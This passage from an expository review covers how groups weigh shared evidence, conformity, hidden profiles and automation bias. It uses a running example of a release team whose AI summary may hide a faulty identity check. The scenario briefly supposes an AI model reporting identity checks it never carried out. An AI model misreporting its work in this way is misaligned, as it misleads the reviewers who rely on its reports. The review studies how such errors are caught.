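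The shared summary breaks the independence condition. Most readers will miss a defect that the summary omits, so the majority's miss rate stays at about 10 percent however many people read it. Under majority rule, teams of five with the summary do better than independent teams of five, but at nine members the two are roughly level, and larger independent teams keep improving. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a stronger result by the political economists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who showed that correlated voters can do worse than a single individual.

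### Information cascades

The cases so far involve reviewers who don't talk to each other. Discussion helps if it brings out what each reviewer saw. But if reviewers hear only each other's conclusions, discussion can produce an information cascade, in which people sensibly follow earlier speakers and never share their own evidence with the group.

Suppose the product is not ready, although beforehand "ready" and "not ready" seemed equally likely. Each reviewer has a private impression that is right 70 percent of the time. They give their verdicts in turn without reasons, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own impression. The first reviewer reports her impression. The second does too, because if her impression differs from the first reviewer's, the evidence is tied. Both are wrong and say "ready" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

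The third reviewer has the correct impression that the product is not ready, but she has already heard two reviewers say "ready". Their two impressions outweigh her one, so she should put the chance that the product is ready at 70 percent, and she says "ready" too. The fourth reviewer realizes that the third would have said this whatever she had seen, and so learns nothing from her verdict. The fourth therefore has the same two verdicts to go on and also says "ready", as does the fifth.

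All five are therefore wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with 0.24 percent if they had voted privately. The majority verdict is only slightly less accurate, wrong about 18 percent of the time instead of 16. But unanimity becomes a poor sign of accuracy, because a unanimous verdict is wrong in about 16 percent of cases when the five speak in turn, compared with 1.4 percent when they vote privately.

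Janis's theory doesn't cover this case, because the third reviewer isn't afraid of anyone and, given what she has heard, she is right to follow. *Rational groupthink* applies his word to a similar process among people who repeatedly receive private signals and watch each other act. They ignore their own signals for long periods, and when the signals are normally distributed, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who can see each other's signals directly. A chair who wants to prevent a cascade should therefore ask people what they saw as well as what they concluded.

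Real people probably don't follow quite so readily. *Steering the Herd* (2025) reports that AI agents overreact to private signals that contradict their prior beliefs, so it takes a stronger public belief to draw them into a cascade, and that studies have found similar biases in humans. But people may also give weight to verdicts that contain no new information. Suppose the fifth reviewer thinks the product isn't ready, but hears four colleagues say it is. If she treats all five impressions as independent and 70 percent accurate, she should be 93 percent sure her colleagues are right. If the four are repeating one summary that is 70 percent accurate, she should be only 50 percent sure.

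Cascades can also form when people decide whether to check an AI's answer. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or verify it. When users learned from their peers' experience, their trust in the AI converged, but over-reliance stayed at about 0.30 on the study's index. It rose to about 0.51 when users found accepting answers unchecked more attractive after seeing others do it. Biswas built that effect into the model, so the simulation shows how such a norm could spread but isn't evidence that it does.

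### Mistaking a repeat for a second opinion

The fifth reviewer may be treating overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake in people who receive advice from an AI system. It gives the example of a physician who doesn't realize that an AI recommendation already takes account of the key test results, so she adds those results to the recommendation and counts them twice.

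In November 2026 the same group extended the theory and applied it to data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They model a person who must answer a yes-or-no question. She and the AI each have some clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. Her two traits are how far she allows for the overlap and how much weight she gives the AI. If she ignores the overlap entirely, a weak AI whose clues she mostly has already makes her less accurate than she would be alone. As the AI improves, the team becomes more accurate than either member alone, and eventually the AI alone becomes more accurate than the team.

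The predicted loss of accuracy is small. If a person who is right 76 percent of the time fully trusts an AI that knows a third of what she knows and nothing else, and she ignores the overlap, the model's formulas put her accuracy at about 75 percent. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a reposted MIT press release, states that performance suffers more if the AI is more capable. With full trust, this holds in the formulas only while the AI has less than about a third as much evidence as the person. Beyond that, accuracy rises as the AI improves. Misplaced confidence may be the more serious problem, because a person who thinks she has had a second opinion has less reason to keep looking.

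Kong and colleagues reanalyzed data from an existing study, ChatBench. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and could change their own. Among the 2,199 pairs of answers in the reanalysis, accuracy rose from 61 percent before the advice to 82 percent after it.

The workers' main mistake was trusting the AI too little. They gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. GPT-4o alone was right 88 percent of the time, while people using it were right 85 percent of the time. The data also showed that people did not completely ignore the overlap, but could not show how much of it they allowed for.

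This is evidence against the idea that people accept whatever an AI system produces, but it has little bearing on the release review. The estimated overlap was only 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, and every worker had formed an answer before seeing the AI's. Colleagues who have all read the same four pages, and little else, overlap almost completely. Nobody in ChatBench had to judge how much weight to give such colleagues' agreement.

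The model also suggests that a more capable AI won't necessarily bring more unfamiliar evidence. If an AI draws its clues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap is the share of the pool that the person already knows, however many clues the AI holds. Developers could reduce the overlap by training the AI on what its users tend to miss. In the model, this raises the team's accuracy even if the AI itself doesn't improve.

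### Early lock-in when everyone shares everything

Cascades form because people share their verdicts but not their evidence. Sharing all the evidence can create a different problem, and Gao and Bai (2025) tested a case of this in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*. Ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and learned after each hire whether it had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw an accurate record of every choice and outcome in their network.

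The researchers ran this with simulated agents that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, with agents based on GPT-4o, and with 2,000 online participants who earned bonuses for successful hires.

| Who hired | Rounds | Extra success from sharing when one group was best | Hires under sharing when all groups were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rational agents | 1,000 | 2.1% | Over half went to a few groups, and some groups got under 1% |
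| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | About 80% went to one group |
| Online participants | 50 | 17% | One group got over half of the final-round hires in more than 78% of trials |

Sharing helped when some groups were better than others. When all ten groups were equally good, all ten managers saw the same lucky early run for one group and stopped trying the others. Managers who worked alone saw different lucky runs, so their hires stayed spread out. A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern.

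The lock-in harmed the candidates whom nobody hired and left the managers knowing little about most of the groups. It did not make the managers less successful, because the groups were equal and no choice could be wrong. Something similar could happen in a release team if one early failure drew all five reviewers to the same part of the product and the rest went untested. This is only an analogy, because Gao and Bai studied hiring and gave their managers no defect to find.

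### Whether a different AI model counts as another reviewer

A company worried about relying on a single summary might have a second developer's model write another. How much the second summary helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. On another, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. When the researchers used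 one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Kohli applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 sentence pairs that had each been labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, coincidentally the same as in the release review, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

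Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that comparable human panels are worth four to six independent votes, but this comparison is biased in the humans' favor because it draws their votes from the same pool of labels that defines the right answer and treats the annotators as interchangeable. Many of the items are also ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

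*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not identify which one. A release team that can check a disputed claim against the raw records can make use of a single correct model even when the others outvote it.

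Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and make fewer mistakes. But if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be common to several models.

Hiring provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's screening algorithms. Significantly more applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In other hiring data, where employers did not share a vendor, assuming independence had predicted the rate of such rejections accurately. The study shows that the employers' decisions were correlated, but not necessarily their errors, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

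Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the identity behind the release-review calculation. The chance that two checkers both accept a false claim is p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. Checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent both accept 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors are independent, and up to 5 percent if their errors are positively correlated.

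Researchers tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but they still both accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs within a family. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A company that chooses a second model because it is different may get a less accurate one, and the extra errors may cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

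Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. A team can ask both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. In the release review, these might be "the assistant carried out every identity check it reported" and "the assistant reported at least one identity check it did not carry out." If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. If both accept the first and reject the second, their answers are consistent but could still be wrong, so someone has to check the raw records.

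## Experiments on social and time pressure in groups without AI

Checking the raw records helps a release team only if the person who finds something tells the others and they take it seriously. Psychologists have tested both steps in groups without AI since the 1950s.

### Asch's line experiments

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a male college student among six to eight others and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority went along with its wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time.

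About a quarter of the students never gave in, while a few gave in on nearly every trial. In interviews afterward, some of those who yielded said they had decided that the majority must be right. Others had suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but agreed anyway. In a release review, a private note might therefore bring out the doubts of reviewers who only went along with the group, but not of those who were persuaded, since they no longer have any. All the students who yielded underestimated how often they had done it, so teams asked whether they felt pressure will probably underreport it.

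Asch then varied the size of the majority and broke its unanimity.

| What the student faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Four to fifteen opponents | 31% to 37% |
| A majority, with one partner who answered correctly | About a quarter of the rate without a partner |
| A majority, with one dissenter even further from the truth | 9% |

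Adding opponents beyond three hardly mattered, but a single ally greatly reduced students' errors. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority freed most students to trust their eyes. When an ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally. They rose less if he left for an appointment. A reviewer who raises a doubt and then withdraws it may therefore leave a hesitant colleague less able to resist the majority than a reviewer who raises it and then has to leave the meeting early.

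*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) replicated Asch's conformity result with students in Bern, who gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent when they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The group also influenced political opinions. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of the students agreed, compared with 29 percent when the group said no.

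A franc is a small reward, but a larger one may not reduce conformity when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify someone they had seen, after hearing two confederates give the wrong answer. A chance of winning $20 cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, and other studies of incentives have conflicting results. The finding may still apply to the fifth reviewer, whose question is hard because she cannot tell whether the fault lies in the test or the product. People who badly want to be right about something unclear have good reason to consider what others think.

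*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies, criticizes the use of Asch's experiments to teach that people conform, since roughly two thirds of the answers under pressure were independent. That finding is more reassuring when several people know the relevant fact than when only one does. If each person who knows about a fault has a one-in-three chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody speaks is 33 percent when only one of five reviewers has seen the record, but about 0.4 percent when all five have seen it and decide separately.

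### Closed leaders and close-knit groups

Janis expected the worst decisions from groups that, unlike Asch's, were close-knit and had a directive leader. Flowers tested both conditions at once in 1977. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) describes how groups of four students, either friends or strangers, had to rescue an elite high school from money problems, failing teachers and a possible strike. Flowers had trained some leaders in a closed style, in which they stated their own proposal at the start and stressed that the team must agree. Open leaders waited to give theirs until everyone else had made suggestions.

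Groups with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts from the case than groups with open leaders. According to a popular account on The Good Men Project, the open groups shared almost twice as many facts and made 25 percent more proposals. Groups of friends did no worse than groups of strangers. Members under closed leaders reported feeling as free to express their opinions as members under open leaders did, and they agreed with the decision as much. A release team could therefore leave out many relevant facts and still sincerely describe its meeting as open.

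A year later, Courtright asked first-year students for the best way to recruit students to the University of Iowa. He told some groups that their members were compatible and others that they probably would not get along. He then told some groups that arguing is the best way to solve a problem, others that cooperation was necessary and time was short, and others only the time limit. Among groups given the cooperation instruction, the compatible ones, whose condition was closest to groupthink, voiced less disagreement than the incompatible ones, but their solutions were no fewer and no worse. That instruction combined social pressure with time pressure, so the experiment cannot show which one reduced disagreement.

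Leana (1985) compared groups of strangers with groups of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which of five employees a struggling company should lay off. The established groups shared more information than the strangers, the reverse of what Janis's theory predicts. Directive leaders again reduced the number of solutions discussed. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, adds that groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less. Flowers had found no such gap, so directive leaders may persuade some groups but only keep others from voicing disagreement.

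Turner and colleagues suspected that these experiments had not made groups cohesive or threatened enough. They had 60 groups of three undergraduates advise a factory where a slow worker was holding up an assembly line. Coders rated the solutions from 1 to 7. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and had members list what they had in common, while members of other groups listed their differences. To create threat, they set up a video camera and said that training classes would watch the recordings of groups that worked badly.

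Groups with both cohesion and threat averaged 2.4, those with threat alone 3.9, those with cohesion alone 3.4, and those with neither 2.3. Janis had predicted the poor result under cohesion and threat, and no published experiment had produced it before. There was less support for his explanation. Members of cohesive groups said they were more comfortable raising objections, and neither cohesion nor threat changed how many alternatives or facts members could list afterward. In a follow-up experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when the researchers gave them a distraction to blame for a poor performance. Turner and colleagues concluded that the groups had been protecting their image.

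Cohesion has been a weak predictor of decision quality in laboratory studies. Esser reports that a meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, covering nine experiments, found no overall relation between the two, though cohesion based on personal liking may do harm in larger groups. Leadership has been a stronger predictor, and not only among students. Kyle (1980), in *Groupthink in decision making*, varied leadership, cohesion and stress in four-person groups drawn from 192 government and corporate staff, who discussed immigration and capital punishment. Leadership style had the largest effect on both the atmosphere and the quality of the discussion. In a later experiment, *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts and decided sooner. Groups made up of people inclined to conform did no differently from others, so choosing reviewers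 who are less inclined to conform may not help a company much.

Aldag and Fuller objected that a leader who shuts down discussion will have less discussion almost by definition. This objection only partly applies to Flowers's finding that members raised fewer facts when the leader pressed for agreement on one proposal, because such a leader could still have let them raise every relevant fact.

### Facts that only one member knows

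People can also leave out a fact without feeling any pressure. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains how this happens with a small example. Three people must choose between options A and B. Seven equally convincing facts favor A and four favor B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they pooled all their facts, they would choose A. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because members can find the best option only by pooling facts they hold separately.

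Stasser and Titus argued that discussion favors B for two reasons. A fact that more people know is more likely to come up, because only one of them has to remember and mention it. People also tend to recall and argue for facts that support what they already prefer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two reasons combine. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability 0.3, a fact known to one person comes up 30 percent of the time, and a fact known to all three comes up about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Each member hears on average 1.2 new facts for A, because the other two hold four that she lacks. She ends with 4.2 facts for A and four for B, which is just enough to change her mind. But if members who prefer B mention facts for A only 20 percent of the time, she hears 0.8 new ones and ends with 3.8 for A and four for B. The group then chooses B, although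 nobody has hidden anything.

To test this, Stasser and Titus had four-person groups of students choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive traits, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read the full profiles, and 83 percent of these groups chose A. In other groups, each member saw only two of A's positive traits but all four of B's, while most of B's negative traits went to one member each. Together the four members still had every fact, but only about a quarter of these groups chose A. In a third set of groups, the researchers arranged the facts so that members would start split between B and C, hoping the disagreement would draw out more information, but these groups did no better.

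In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one member knew, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. The share of separately held facts that a group mentioned had a strong correlation, .56, with the quality of its decision, accounting for about 31 percent of the variation in quality.

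Discussing what everyone already knows does little harm in itself. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality. A release team can therefore go through the AI summary line by line as long as it also leaves time for what members know from other sources.

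Sharing every fact may not be enough for a group to choose well. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Most still missed the best candidate because they judged new facts by how well these fit their first preference. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues pointed out that such experiments still allowed some social influence, since the supposed discussion could confirm the facts behind a reader's first choice. They too conclude that people tend to keep a poor initial preference even without a faulty group process. If the fifth reviewer describes the strange record after her colleagues have privately settled on release, they may understand her and still decide that it proves little.

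Her case is easier than a hidden profile in one respect, because a confirmed false identity check could stop a launch by itself, whereas no single fact decides the outcome in these experiments. Until someone confirms it, though, it is one ambiguous fact to weigh against four pages.

### Deadlines and stress

Time pressure could make a hidden profile harder to solve even if nobody became anxious. Suppose a shorter meeting cuts the chance that a person mentions a given fact from 0.3 to 0.1. Facts known to all three members are then 2.7 times as likely to come up as facts known to only one, up from 2.2 times. Each member hears an average of only 0.4 new facts for A, ends with 3.4 facts for A against four for B, and still prefers B. In a group whose members already preferred the right option, the shorter meeting would save time without making the decision worse.

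In their attentional focus model, Janice Kelly and Steven Karau similarly proposed that time pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most central to the task. Members discuss less, agree sooner and give more weight to the preferences they arrived with. This helps when the problem's obvious features are the ones that matter, and harms the decision when the answer depends on something that looks minor or that few members know. In an experiment they published in 1999, groups chose which of two drugs a company should market, and time pressure could improve or worsen the choice depending on members' initial preferences. If the model is right, a deadline in the release review is most dangerous after a reassuring but incomplete summary has given everyone the same starting preference.

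Deadlines may affect groups partly by making them want closure. *Shared Information Bias*, a teaching text from the University of Kansas, cites work by Postmes and colleagues showing that groups favor shared facts more strongly when they want to reach closure, as a group with a deadline might, and less when they want to make the best possible decision. This suggests that a chair can offset some of the effect of a deadline by changing what members think the meeting is for. Mann and Tan's experiment, in which merely warning people to hurry made them less careful, is consistent with this.

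The evidence for an effect of time pressure is weaker outside the laboratory. Esser notes that in two comparisons of historical decisions, situational factors, including time pressure, did not predict groupthink. This is compatible with the laboratory results, since a rushed group can overlook a fact without showing any of the symptoms Janis described.

Stress without a deadline has a different effect on how people treat their teammates. Many writers on organizations expected crises to concentrate authority, with subordinates deferring more and leaders listening less. Driskell and Salas (1991) tested this in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* with 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw a partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The experimenters had arranged for the partner to disagree on most trials.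 The partner, whom the students met only on video, was either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. To create stress, the experimenters warned half the students that tear gas would enter the room (none did) and said that only the student's own final score would count for the team.

| How often the student switched to the partner's answer | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| The partner outranked the student | 43.0% | 58.9% |
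| The student outranked the partner | 26.7% | 40.5% |

The students with the lower rank deferred more under stress, as expected, but those with the higher rank did too, by nearly the same amount. This is partly consistent with an earlier experiment by Gladstein and Reilly, which Aldag and Fuller describe. In that experiment, threat restricted how groups in a business simulation handled information but did not concentrate influence among fewer members.

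This suggests that a chair under strain may be more willing than usual to listen to a junior reviewer, but the reviewer has to speak first. The Navy students saw their partner's choice automatically, so the experiment measured how people respond to disagreement, not whether they voice it. Driskell and Salas also describe a flight simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

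The Navy experiment used patterns with no objectively right answer, so switching could not improve a judgment, and the results do not show that stressed people decide better. Driskell and Salas suggest that the students may have wanted more information or to share the responsibility. A chair who only wants to share the responsibility might welcome four approvals as readily as one well-founded objection. Driskell and Salas also caution that leaders of large organizations, who have many sources of information, may still turn to a few trusted subordinates.

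### From strangers in a laboratory to a standing team

The percentages in these experiments are a poor guide to how often a company's reviewers stay silent, because most of the groups consisted of students who met once, and nobody's promotion depended on what they said.

A history of working together could push the results in either direction. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify the culprit in a criminal case. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member held some of the critical clues alone, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best, because they pooled information while strangers tended to add up their opinions. Experiments on strangers may therefore exaggerate how badly an established team shares what its members know. However, members who knew each other in these studies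 did not have their careers at stake, as colleagues on a real team might.

Longer studies show that habits also matter. Schippers and Rus (2021), in *Majority Decision-Making Works Best Under Conditions of Leadership Ambiguity*, followed 81 teams through a seven-week business simulation. Majority voting worked better in teams whose members shared the view that the task required them to exchange and combine information, especially when the team had no clear leader. The researchers observed these differences and did not assign them, so successful teams may have developed better habits over the seven weeks, which a group that meets for 20 minutes has no time to do.

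The tasks are also narrower than a release decision. In a hidden profile, the best option is the one to which the experimenter assigned the most favorable facts, and the group's members already have all of those facts between them. A release team might pool everything it knows and still lack the answer, because someone has to spend two days finding out whether the identity check failed. These experiments gave people little chance to look for evidence, so they show how pressure affects the way groups share and weigh information, but not how it affects their search for more.

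## Experiments on whether teams catch a machine's mistake

Groups in the hidden-profile experiments had every fact they needed but often failed to mention some of them. Automation researchers have studied whether people look at a fact in plain view when a machine has not pointed it out. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two flight simulations from the 1990s that tested this. She worked on them with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

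### Flight simulations with an imperfect aid

In the first simulation, 80 students each flew eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

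The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six.

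The aid still raised overall accuracy, from about 84 correct responses to 89. On the 88 events where it worked, students who had it responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for those who didn't. On the 12 where it failed, Skitka's totals imply 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it. These figures suggest the aid was worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did nearly twice as much harm as a mistake elsewhere. Missing a fault that an AI summary left out could easily be that harmful for a release team, which exists to find what earlier checks overlooked.

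A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so many of the omission errors were probably lapses of sustained attention. They are weak evidence about reviewers who have hours to read a summary. The commission errors are closer to failures of decision vigilance, because the instruction and the evidence against it were on the screen together and the student only had to compare them.

In the second simulation, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls, but both partners were responsible for watching the display. On average, crews made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors, and pairs did no better than students flying alone.

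If a student alone misses 31 percent of the unannounced events (1.85 of six) and two partners notice events independently, a pair should miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 events. Judging by the spread of the scores, the experiment was large enough to detect that large a drop in missed events, but it could easily have failed to detect a smaller one, such as half an event.

Skitka also tested some simple remedies. Telling crews that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Crews who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for crews who were told only that they could verify instructions.

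The training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction reminds people of their training, but nothing reminds them when the aid fails to announce an event. Teaching reviewers about automation bias might therefore help the fifth reviewer, who has seen a record that contradicts the summary, but not the other four.

### Why a second person may add nothing

Before the experiment, Skitka saw reasons to expect either result. People sometimes work harder when others are present, but they may put less effort into a shared task than into one that is theirs alone, which psychologists call social loafing. She cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

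Loafing on that scale could cancel the benefit of a second observer. If the two members of a pair miss events independently, the pair misses 31 percent when each member misses about 56 percent, which is less than double the rate for one person working alone.

Divided responsibility can have the same effect on people who are working hard. Each partner may assume that the other, or the aid, is watching the gauges. In the first simulation, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds (correlations of .44 or higher). They reported this feeling after the flights, however, so some of their answers may reflect mistakes they had already noticed.

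Skitka did not measure loafing or responsibility in the pairs, and the design suggests more ordinary explanations. Co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on, in place of a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Both partners also watched the same display and had the same aid, so their errors were probably correlated.

The remedy for a release team depends on which explanation is correct. Making one named reviewer responsible for each claim in the summary might stop loafing, but it would help little if that reviewer had no time to open the records. If the problem is that everyone starts from the same summary, at least one person needs to work without it.

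### Groups that discuss an AI recommendation

Most research on AI advice has studied people who decide alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups. In the experiment, 326 online workers judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in several US states have used to assess this risk. Some workers decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

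Groups followed the AI's predictions more than individuals did, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong. These two effects can cancel out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups and individuals. For example, if an AI is right two times in three, following its correct advice 4 percentage points more often raises accuracy as much as following its wrong advice 8 points more often lowers it.

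In the chat logs, members used the AI's prediction as a starting point for their own judgments and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed, which may explain how it gained influence. A tiebreaker lets members settle a disagreement without finding out who was right, when they would otherwise have to explain their reasons or look for more evidence.

Discussion had some benefits. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong prediction, and their decisions were fairer by a measure that compares accuracy across defendants' races. Groups whose members had more varied thinking styles relied on the AI less but were no more accurate, so lower reliance is not a success in itself.

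Nobody in this experiment could look anything up, so a member who suspected that a prediction was wrong could only argue against it. The fifth reviewer can show her colleagues the record, and a team with such evidence may be better at correcting an AI system than these groups were.

### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

Teams of experts can catch most of an AI system's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed nine teams of experienced quiz players through 24 games. Each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On the bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw each AI teammate's answer, confidence score and explanation, and discussed what final answer to give.

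The players' first answers were right 43 percent of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59 percent, and the final answers 82 percent. When players were right at first, they switched to an AI teammate's wrong answer only 1.7 percent of the time. Players missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI.

Those averages combine cases where the AI systems agreed with cases where they didn't. Players most often cited agreement between the systems as their reason for changing an answer. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched 82 percent of the time, but when the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45 percent of the time, even if one of them was right. When both systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10 percent of the time. If one system repeated the team's mistake, the team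 rejected the other system's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. A release team that asks a second AI model to confirm its view could likewise become harder to correct if that model shares the team's mistake.

The 1.7 percent figure also excludes teams that did not start with a correct answer. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in it, and they then adopted an AI answer 96 percent of the time. The AI was right in 73 percent of those cases. A team that knew nothing and accepted a wrong answer did not count as over-relying. This kind of error matters a great deal in the release review, where the four reviewers who have read only the summary are in roughly the same position.

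The teams improved with practice. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27 percent of the time at first and 75 percent by the end. On other questions, an AI system could answer for the team unless the players had muted it, and teams also learned when to mute. One team muted a system as soon as it answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, though 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than they should have.

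Quiz players learn within a minute or so whether an AI teammate was right, whereas a release team may wait months and never learns about faults that no customer reports. The study also had no comparison group of individuals and did not control when the AI systems agreed. The systems may have agreed more often on easier questions, which would explain some of the teams' trust in their agreement.

### One dissenting AI

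The quiz teams' reaction to agreement resembles what Asch found with human majorities. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this reaction more closely by giving individuals advice from panels of AI systems. The 348 participants, online workers who did the tasks in Japanese, each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered once alone and again after seeing advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70 percent of the time.

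Three advisers produced more accurate decisions than one in the income and dating tasks (about 74 percent versus 71 percent for income), but not in the reoffending task. Five advisers were no better than three. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone had no measurable effect on accuracy or reliance.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's answer on a three-AI panel.

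| Task | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenting AI | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

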